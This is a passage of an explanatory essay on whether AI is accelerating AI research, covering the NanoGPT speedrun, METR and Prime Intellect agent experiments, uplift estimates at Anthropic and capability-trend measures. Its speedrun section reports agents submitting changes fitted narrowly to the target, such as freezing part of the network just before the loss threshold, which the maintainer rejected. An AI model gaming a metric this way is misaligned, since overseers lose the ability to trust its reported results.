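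Another way to shorten the wait is to train with less compute. If A triples, a company can train an equally capable model on the same chips in one month instead of three, but that uses the whole gain to save time. With a ninefold gain, the company could finish in a month and still have three times the effective compute of the original run. But if the best algorithms need large training runs, shortening the run also loses some of their advantage. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence on how much training time will limit progress, and consider it unclear how much either workaround can help.

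## What has the NanoGPT speedrun shown about small improvements?

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that Keller Jordan, a machine learning researcher, launched in May 2024. Contestants race to train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. The clock stops when the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls to 3.28 on a fixed sample. Contestants can change the model's structure, the rule for adjusting its parameters, and the code that runs on the chips. Results vary from run to run, so the rules in the contest's code repository, *modded nanogpt*, require a statistical test (p < 0.01) before a new record counts.

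Training took about 45 minutes when the speedrun began. By April 2026, METR had counted 82 records, which together cut the time to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup. The chips stayed the same, so algorithmic efficiency (A) rose close to 33-fold. The essay *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* used AI systems to estimate how much computation each record needed, and found that computation and training time fell together. Most of the speedup therefore came from methods that need less computation, not from running the same computation faster.

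Progress slowed sharply around the nineteenth record, in January 2025. The table uses METR's figures to compare the periods before and after the slowdown. The last row is METR's rough estimate of what the contestants' time was worth.

| | May 2024 to January 2025 | January 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records | about 19 | about 63 |
| Combined speedup | 14x | 2.3x |
| Average gain per record | 15% | 1.3% |
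| Human labour per 1% gain | $200 | $2,500 |

In the second period, many small gains compounded. No single record contributed more than 8%, but together they more than doubled training speed. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by sixteen changes from one stretch of 2025, ranging from half a second to four seconds each. Ten changed the model or how it learns, for example by removing part of its first layer. The other six were engineering changes, such as fetching the next batch of text before the chips needed it.

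### Borrowed ideas first, new ones later

In April 2026, a researcher at METR used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help classify the first 77 records by how deep each idea was and where it came from. Over those records, training became 31 times as fast. Shallow ideas, such as updating a software library or tuning a single setting, and moderate ones, which took some expertise to adapt, together made it about 21 times as fast. Record 12, for instance, gained 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool that is sophisticated but was easy to adopt. Deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed only a further 1.5x or so.

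Ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or libraries contributed 6.7x, ideas they adapted contributed 3.0x, and ideas they invented contributed 1.6x. These factors multiply to roughly the full 31x. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The contestants began by catching up with published research, so their early pace is weak evidence of how fast researchers at the frontier can make discoveries, and the later records are better evidence.

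The single early invention, Muon, also shows that a speedup within the contest can understate an idea's value. Muon is a rule for adjusting a model's numbers during training, and developers later used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

### The cost of a 1% gain

METR published a second study in July 2026 on how much work the records had taken. It interviewed two contributors who had set 25 records between them and asked for details of six. Those six took about 142 hours and sped up training by 9.8% in total, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. The contributors spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

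For the rest of the contest, METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code changes and discussions behind each record and asked how long an experienced engineer would have needed. Its estimates averaged 13 hours per record, or 10 hours per 1% gain. They were too low on the six records METR could check, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58 to match the contributors' totals. This gives about 16 hours per 1% gain, which METR values at $2,500, at $150 an hour. The corrected estimates agree with the interviews partly because METR used the interviews to correct them.

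The effort needed for a 1% gain stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. In the Jones model, with a steady number of researchers, each doubling of A multiplies this effort by 2^β. Halving the training time is one doubling of A, so the roughly constant effort implies that β, the measure of diminishing returns, is close to 0.

This result is surprising because Bloom and colleagues found a positive β in almost every area they studied. A β close to 0 across AI research would put the returns to research (r) far above the threshold for acceleration. Both contributors said that the remaining ideas had become harder to find, but that their tools and intuitions had improved enough to compensate. The Jones model combines these two opposing effects in β.

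### How much the flat cost proves

The hours needed for a 1% gain stayed flat, which is good evidence against very steep diminishing returns in this contest. If β were above 3, as Bloom and colleagues estimated for the US economy, the hours would have risen more than eightfold, and METR would almost certainly have noticed. But the dispute over AI is about much smaller values of β. At a β of 0.5, the hours would have risen by only 41%, for example from 14 to 20. The six records in the interviews ranged from 4 to 53 hours per 1%, so METR could easily have missed a rise of that size.

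The Opus 4.6 estimates don't help much. They show no trend over time, but they also bear little relation to the times contributors reported. The model estimated about 7 hours for one record that took 40. If its estimates were mostly random variation around 13 hours, they would show no trend even if the real time needed had risen. One point in their favour is that METR told the model to allow for the growing complexity of the code, which should have raised its later estimates.

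METR's totals also leave out a lot of work. Three of the six records drew on outside papers, and METR didn't count the time spent on that research. One contributor estimated that he spent another 500 hours over the year thinking about and discussing ideas, which he didn't assign to any particular record. That is a large amount compared with METR's estimate of about 1,650 hours for everyone's work on all 82 records. Some contributors also had help from AI systems, which could have kept the hours per gain flat even if the problems were getting harder.

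The result also depends on where the count begins. Between the middle of the first period and the middle of the second, A rose almost sixfold and the effort needed for a 1% gain rose more than twelvefold. This implies a β of about 1.4, which is too high because researchers outside the contest had already done most of the work behind the early gains. But the measure of effort in the second period, which was flat, also excludes outside research, and METR doubts that it would stay flat over a wider range.

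Compute didn't limit the contributors much. Both interviewees had used about $3,000 to $4,000 worth of chip time across all their records, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". This is to be expected when a full training run takes two minutes, and it doesn't show whether a frontier laboratory could find enough improvements without large experiments.

### AI agents in the contest

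In 2025, AI agents struggled to reproduce known records even with hints, according to *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*. But four of the first 77 records, all from late 2025 or early 2026, are credited to an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate, though many recent human records were similar. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a problem people had missed for months. The public record doesn't show how much these agents spent, how often they failed, or how much direction people gave them.

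METR tested what agents could do alone by starting six AI models from record 78, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each could use 32 H100 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of running the model. METR chose a recent record because the models might remember how people had improved older ones. In earlier runs from record 12, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and then did so.

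All six agents appeared to make progress, but when METR re-ran each apparent improvement at least 40 times, the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. These gains equal one or two typical human records.

METR then compared the agents with people by calculating an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. On smaller budgets, the agent would achieve more. Opus 4.8 had the highest horizon, $3,300, and GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had the lowest, $0. After spending $3,300, Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.3%, as much as people would have gained for the same money at $2,500 of labour per 1%. After spending the full $10,000, it had gained only 1.5%, while people could have expected to gain about 4%.

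The horizon is very sensitive to the assumed cost of human work.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120. The agents gain very little from extra spending late in a run, so even a small change in that cost moves the crossing point a long way. The $14,400 figure is larger than the budget for the whole run, so it is extrapolated from the agent's results. METR thinks it has probably underestimated human effort, in which case the agents compare better than the middle row suggests. The speedups of 1% and 1.5% are more reliable because they don't depend on the human cost.

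The agents also spent money inefficiently. In most runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to so many chips. METR expects a better setup would reduce the cost but probably wouldn't raise the largest speedup the agents could reach.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes from the two best agents and judged about 70% of them good enough to accept. The accepted changes accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, or speedups of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. He called GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data the "coolest one", but said the agents' changes in general were "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. He rejected changes that worked only because they were fitted closely to the target, such as freezing part of the network just before the loss reached 3.28.

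### Why not run the agent again?

Even if an agent can beat a person on a budget of $1,000, running it ten times won't give ten times the gain. METR explains why with the apple-picking model, which Cunningham and Shetty proposed in 2026. In this model, possible improvements are like apples on a tree. Agents can pick the low ones cheaply, but only people can also reach the high ones.

Suppose there are ten easy improvements, each worth a 1% speedup. An agent finds each one for $500, while a person spends $2,500 on each improvement, whether it is easy or hard. After spending $5,000, the agent has found all ten and the person has found two. The agent can't find any more, so the person catches up after spending $25,000, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. A second copy of the agent would find no easy improvements left.

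In this model, running more copies of an agent, or running them more cheaply, speeds up research only until the easy improvements run out. A longer-lasting increase requires agents that can find harder improvements. Tadepalli's distinction between efficiency and capability leads to a similar conclusion. A series of better AI models could still raise the pace repeatedly, because each one would find improvements that the last one couldn't.

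METR's results fit the apple-picking model fairly well, since the agents made most of their gains early and then fell behind people. But the newer AI models kept finding improvements as their spending rose into the thousands of dollars, and each doubling added a roughly similar gain. The apple-picking model also predicts that an agent's performance relative to people depends on how many of the improvements were already found by other agents, but not on how many were found by people. Comparing runs from early and late records could test this, but the models remembered later records, which spoiled METR's runs from record 12.

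### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reported a much larger gain from an AI agent. In an experiment he called autoresearch, he had left the agent to improve nanochat, his own code for training small language models. Fortune (2026), citing his post, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 changes that sped up training. Together, the changes cut a larger model's training time by 11%.

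Training time here means the time needed to train a model as capable as GPT-2, as measured in nanochat by a set of standard tests called CORE. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now* (2026), drawing on Karpathy's account, reports that the agent worked on a model with 12 layers and that its changes also worked at 24 layers, where training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The separate gains added up, which is encouraging because combined gains are often smaller than the individual ones predict. But the 24-layer model is still very small by frontier standards.

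Karpathy's agent gained an average of about 0.6% per change, well within the range of what METR's agents found, but it found twenty such changes. Karpathy had tuned nanochat carefully, but the speedrun code had already been through 78 records from dozens of competing contributors, so nanochat probably had many more easy improvements left. People would have found them cheaply too. If gains on nanochat cost as little as they did early in the speedrun, about $200 per 1%, a person could have matched the agent's result for around $2,300 of labour. Nobody has measured the human cost on nanochat, so the agent's 11% gain doesn't show that it was better value than a person.

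### Do newer agents reach higher?

Agents have set faster times since METR's runs. In June 2026, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* presented a system that proposes an idea, tests it, and uses the result to choose its next experiment. BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results* reports that the system cut the speedrun time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, a gain of nearly 3%. That is about twice Opus 4.8's gain, and from a harder starting point. At METR's rate, the same gain would cost about $7,000 in human labour, but a full comparison would also need the cost of Recursive's search.

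The AI company Prime Intellect has run the largest tests, on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants can change only the learning rule and a few related settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks in the spring. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

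However, the agents relied heavily on methods that people were publishing at the same time. Claude found one of the most important, called Contra-Muon, only because it checked for new submissions after the staff restarted it. When Prime Intellect required the agents to produce new ideas, they couldn't improve on the baseline. The staff also intervened about 100 times, though mostly to check on progress.

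*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by Prime Intellect in August, tested 18 models in 153 runs without internet access. Each agent started from 3,290 steps, while the best human result was 2,600. The table shows how much of this gap four of the models closed. The results after 24 hours are the fairer comparison because Prime Intellect extended only the most promising runs.

| | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the best run | Length of that run |
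|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |

After 24 hours, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 8% of the gap, so the difference between Opus 5 and Fable 5 at that point could be chance. But both did far better than Opus 4.8, the strongest model in METR's study. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* points out that METR tested neither Opus 5 nor Fable 5. METR's expenditure horizons are therefore probably out of date, but Prime Intellect's results can't replace them because those results don't compare costs with human labour.

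Fable 5 also kept improving for much longer than the apple-picking model suggests for an agent with a fixed reach. It made half its progress on the first day and the other half over the following week. Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models came up with similar ideas, and the best did better mainly because they experimented more carefully. They repeated tests with borderline results, retried ideas that had failed under earlier settings, and removed changes that no longer helped. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that worked, it tried pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

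Prime Intellect also cites a test with smaller gains, in which the AI company Intology gave agents about 2.7 days and no internet access. The agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. None of Prime Intellect's own 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the company doesn't know whether this is a limit of the models or a result of how it set up the contest. Agents could still make rapid progress without new methods, since people achieved most of their 31-fold speedup with shallow and moderate ideas. The lack of new methods would matter more once published ideas ran low, as they did for the human contestants after the first 20 records.

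## How much does AI now speed up the work of AI researchers?

The agents in the speedrun worked alone on one short program. Inside AI companies, people still direct most of the research, so the relevant measure is how much more they get done with AI tools than without them. Estimates of this factor, called uplift, range from below 1 in early 2025 to about 12 in October 2026. AI systems improved a great deal between those dates, but the estimates also measure different things, and the highest tend to come from measures only distantly related to research progress.

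### Eight times as much code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged (added to its shared codebase), up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's code and the remainder includes files that no person wrote. But this share is a poor measure of speed. Engineers would get no more done, even with the same share, if they spent as long instructing Claude and checking its work as they used to spend writing code.

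Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after the rate had stayed flat for four years. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the measure counts lines of code without accounting for their value.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that eight times as much code still implies an uplift of more than 2x. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI speeds up nothing else, and that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. He also assumes at first that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. In his simplest model, the uplift is the growth in code raised to the power of the share of time that coding used to take:

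uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83

This conflicts with Amdahl's law only if research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. The law then caps the uplift at 2x when half of the work gets no faster. Researchers would spend the time they saved on coding on the other half of the job, where they could at most double their output, so they could use only twice as much code. Since they merged eight times as much, Kwa concludes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work.

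How well code can substitute for everything else is unknown, so Kwa tries a range of values for the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two.

| σ | Speedup in coding needed to explain 8x code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

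The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers must now code extremely fast, which leaves them most of the day for everything else. If it is a good substitute, they spend nearly all day coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough to produce the same amount of code. These effects cancel almost exactly when the amount of code grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to the factor of 8 here.

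The result is much more sensitive to the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa chose half because it is roughly the median of what the people he asked considered reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it. The simple formula gives an uplift of 2.3x at 40% and 2x at a third, so his claim fails if coding took up less than a third of the job.

The eightfold rise in code per person at Anthropic also overstates the uplift if much of the new code is padding. Kwa estimates that developers in a 2025 METR trial wrote about 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, though this comes from only ten people and the true factor could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code has grown wordier by the same amount, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold. Allowing also for AI helping less with important code than with routine code gives an uplift between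 1.8x and 2.1x. Kwa doubts that padding explains much more than this, because Claude already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when the amount per person was only 2.5 times its old level.

Some new code works but adds little value. For example, people at METR have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method as a single sanity check, which nobody would have done by hand. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suspects that the real increase, after accounting for padding and low-value code, is about 2.5-fold, which would make the uplift only 1.6x. Rush also questions whom the figure covers, since it counts everyone who merged code in the past year, not just researchers.

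Kwa's central estimate, after considering these problems, is an uplift of about 2.5x. He makes a good case that an uplift near 1x is hard to reconcile with so much code. The case for 2x is weaker because it depends on the quality of the code, which only Anthropic has the data to check.

### What researchers report

Another approach is to ask people how much more they produce. METR (2026) surveyed engineers and researchers about how much AI tools had raised the value of their work, and the estimates ranged from 1.4x to 2x depending on the measure. Anthropic has polled its own staff several times, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the latest results, from informal polls on Slack.

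| Who answered | AI tools in question | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey | Those of March 2025, in hindsight | 1.3x |
| METR's survey | Those of March 2026 | 2x |
| 16 Anthropic employees | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2x (median) |
| 130 people on Anthropic's research teams | Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 4x (median) |
| Anthropic employees, on Slack | Claude Mythos 5 | about 6x |
| Anthropic employees, on Slack | Best internal model, October 2026 | about 12x |

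The trend is probably real, since the reported uplift rises with each better model, but the reported levels are doubtful. One example is the 4x figure from March 2026. Anthropic's engineers merged 5.8 times as much code that quarter as they used to, which gives an uplift of 2.4x in Kwa's simplest model. To reach 4x, they would also have needed to get 2.8 times as much done in everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. Yet in the system card it published with Mythos Preview, Anthropic said the acceleration was mainly in engineering rather than research judgement. Anthropic itself expects the true uplift was somewhat below 4x.

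It isn't clear what 4x means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a literal reading, in which AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast without it. An uplift that large would make the author expect powerful AI far sooner. Respondents may have meant something much weaker, such as how much faster they finish the tasks they now give to Claude.

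Those two readings can differ a lot. Suppose a researcher uses Claude to build a chart of her project's dependencies in ten minutes, when it would have taken her four hours by hand. Claude made her 24 times as fast at this task. But if she would have given up at most fifteen minutes of other work to have the chart, she has gained the equivalent of five minutes rather than nearly four hours. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes greatly reduced one kind of error, but Anthropic gives them as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so they didn't save the company four years of labour.

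METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the staff survey cited there provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed it. In METR's own survey, its employees reported less uplift from AI than any other group, possibly because they knew how badly people had estimated their uplift before.

### The trial that found a slowdown

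METR ran a controlled trial with open-source developers in early 2025. It took tasks they were going to do anyway and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. AI made the developers about 20% slower, although they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown is weak evidence about current tools, because the developers used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could manage tasks of about an hour and a half. But the developers also overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, which is a reason to discount self-reports. Kwa thinks their inexperience with AI explains part of this error. Correcting for the same error would reduce Anthropic's 4x to 2.7x. The error may be larger or smaller for other people and better models, but METR's participants were wrong even about whether AI sped them up.

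A new trial with current models would be the obvious way to settle this, but Kwa reports that METR has been unable to run one because developers prefer to use AI. A randomised trial requires people to do some of their work without AI. If they refuse to take part, or withhold the tasks they most want help with, the trial will understate the uplift because the remaining people and tasks are those that benefit least. The refusals suggest that developers now find AI very useful, but they don't show how useful it is.

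METR has looked for substitutes. In one study, published in *Notes*, its collection of informal research updates, it used 5,305 records of its technical staff working with Claude Code to put an upper limit on their productivity gains. Such records can show how long a person would have needed to do what the AI did, but this gives only an upper limit because, as with the dependency chart, the person might never have done the work by hand.

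### How much of the research AI can do

Writing code faster only helps research if it leads to results, so some tests give AI systems the research itself. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about 3x on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

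Anthropic warns against expecting a 52x speedup in real training, since the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. METR's best agent gained only 1.5% in the speedrun, where people had already optimised the code. Comparing models on the same starting code is more meaningful, and shows a very large improvement within a year.

Automatic checks can also make AI work look more useful than it is. Another study in METR's collection found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark.

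Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index to track automation across the company's whole research operation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was on Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human involvement).

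Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. In more than 90% of the work, Claude did at least a large part of the task, under close direction. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

The rise to 26% does not measure speed. A modest improvement in Claude could move many kinds of task from "collaborates" to "leads" at once, and some tasks in the July records may exist only because Claude made them easy to do. Even if the 26% took no human time, that alone would let the same staff do only 1.35 times as much work, by Amdahl's law. Most of any larger uplift must come from the work that people and Claude do together. A further weakness is that Claude rated its own work.

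OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks a skilled person would need a few days to finish. People still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. A success rate for such tasks therefore measures what people and agents can do together, not the share of research that OpenAI has automated.

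### Choosing the next step

To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5 did better than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time.

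The improvement is good evidence of progress, but it is easier to do better than a researcher who has made a mistake. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A tool like this could still save a lot of time by catching detours, if researchers can tell when to ignore it.

In one case, Claude did far better than people on an open-ended problem. Anthropic asked whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. It measured how much each team could close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring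 rule, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

When no such rule exists, the results have been worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and people who have spent months on a question may be hard to please. Still, this test comes closer than the others to what a laboratory needs from an automated researcher, because people who knew the subject judged the finished work.

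### Why progress speeds up less than tasks do

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much extra coding turns into finished software. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. If releases grew with the square root of coding, as research does in Kwa's simplest model, a 180% increase in coding would have produced 67% more releases. The 30% rise implies an exponent of about a quarter instead of a half. With that exponent, Anthropic's eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of 1.7x. This is a loose comparison, because 180% is the study's upper figure and a software release is not a research result, but it suggests that Kwa's formula could overstate the uplift.

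Some of the extra work gets stuck at the next stage. At Anthropic, engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, and staff have far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Anthropic has started using Claude to review code. A retrospective test found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, so it can partly relieve the review bottleneck.

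Research also needs compute, which doesn't increase when people work faster. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested that the speed of AI research depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and compute to the power of 0.45. If compute stays the same, that formula implies that a researcher uplift of 2.83x speeds up research overall by only 1.77x. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5x. The exponents are estimates, but they explain how Kwa could argue for a researcher uplift above 2x while the Mythos Preview system card put the acceleration of the company's overall pace "well short of" a doubling.

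### An outside assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the evidence closest to research progress. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, from August to October, and interviewed Anthropic's staff. According to Infobae's news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had access to data on training, compute and the results of unreleased models.

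METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this estimate is very uncertain. If the estimate is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

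Anthropic's own estimates had also been rising. Six weeks earlier, the company had estimated a speedup of 1.5x or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and it estimated about 1.7x in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to thezvi's newsletter commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR also reviewed the company's August risk report and found that it "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

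A doubled pace is far below the 12x that employees reported on Slack in the same month. METR treated those polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast. But the doubling may reflect a larger speedup in research, because progress on the index comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, and the growth of compute didn't speed up. Published estimates for the industry have algorithmic efficiency tripling and compute quadrupling each year. At those rates, algorithmic progress would have to run at about three times its old pace to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, Greenblatt's rule would imply a researcher uplift of nearly 6x. This rough calculation applies industry averages to one company, but the result is well above Kwa's estimate for the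 spring and about half of what employees reported in October.

The index may exaggerate the acceleration because it covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, which are also the tasks AI companies can most easily train for. METR adds that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. But the estimate could soon be too low if Anthropic automates more of its research. Its staff told METR that AI mostly helps people with their work and contributes little on its own, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

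The hardest part to check is whether AI caused the speedup. Even if faster growth in training compute is ruled out, the cause could be more experiment compute, more staff, or a few good discoveries, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations had that evidence and were still unsure how to interpret it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a response from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That worry is reasonable for technical details, but it applies less to some of the figures that Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to publish, such as the share of technical advances that AI systems produced.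 McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of its pace.

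## Has AI progress itself sped up?

METR's assessment covers one company and depends on evidence outsiders mostly can't see. Public test results are easier to check and cover the whole industry. They show that AI progress clearly sped up in 2024, before AI agents could do much research, and has kept a fairly steady pace since.

### One step up in 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. A newer Epoch AI analysis, with data up to September 1, 2026, divides models by type instead of by date, separating reasoning models from older kinds. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and companies train them heavily with reinforcement learning. The best score has risen 14 points a year since OpenAI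 released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for older kinds of model.

The pace has barely changed since those models arrived. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose 14.8 points a year between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The trend line gives 165.3 for September 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 162 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out that day, scored 167, a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5.

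Shorter periods are misleading because companies release models at irregular intervals. Between early February and late April 2026, the best score rose at a rate of 26 points a year, which looked like a sharp acceleration, but over the next four months it rose by less than one point in total.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested more formally whether the pace was still rising. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the later ones. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a fixed date. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of machine learning problems.

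Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. The best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, with scores jumping when reasoning models appeared and then rising two to three times as fast as before. That pattern is a single increase in pace, but several upward-bending curves fit individual measures about as well, so the test doesn't rule out continuing acceleration.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, a setting that companies haven't focused on in recent training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The step in 2024 may therefore have been smaller in other kinds of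 work.

### METR's doubling times

METR's time horizons appear to show a larger acceleration. The table gives the doubling times METR published in January 2026 for horizons at a 50% success rate.

| Models released since | Horizon doubles every | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17x |

The periods overlap, so the fast growth since 2024 also shortens the doubling times in the other two rows, and the true contrast between early and late models is greater than the table shows. But the later periods contain fewer models, so their trends are less certain. In March, METR corrected an error that had raised the horizons of recent models by up to a quarter. A correction of that size removes about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the fastest rate in the table.

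METR has had trouble extending the series since then. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR added this warning on May 8, 2026, when it also added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon it put at 16 hours or more. It had not added any newer models by the start of September.

To measure a horizon, METR times skilled people on each task and runs the AI model on it six times. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This works well when there are many tasks on both sides of the crossing point, but METR's enlarged task set of January 2026 had only 31 tasks that took people eight hours or more. If a model succeeds at most of those, the crossing point lies beyond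 most of the data, and a few results can change the estimate a lot. The public series of horizon estimates therefore became unreliable just as companies began to report that AI was doing a large share of their research.

### What a total can hide

Even a perfect measure of capability would combine the effects of AI assistance with those of extra staff and chips. The example below uses the earlier round figures, in which physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency (A) threefold. The last column assumes that each doubling of effective compute adds 4.5 points to the ECI.

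| | Physical compute | A | Effective compute | ECI points per year |
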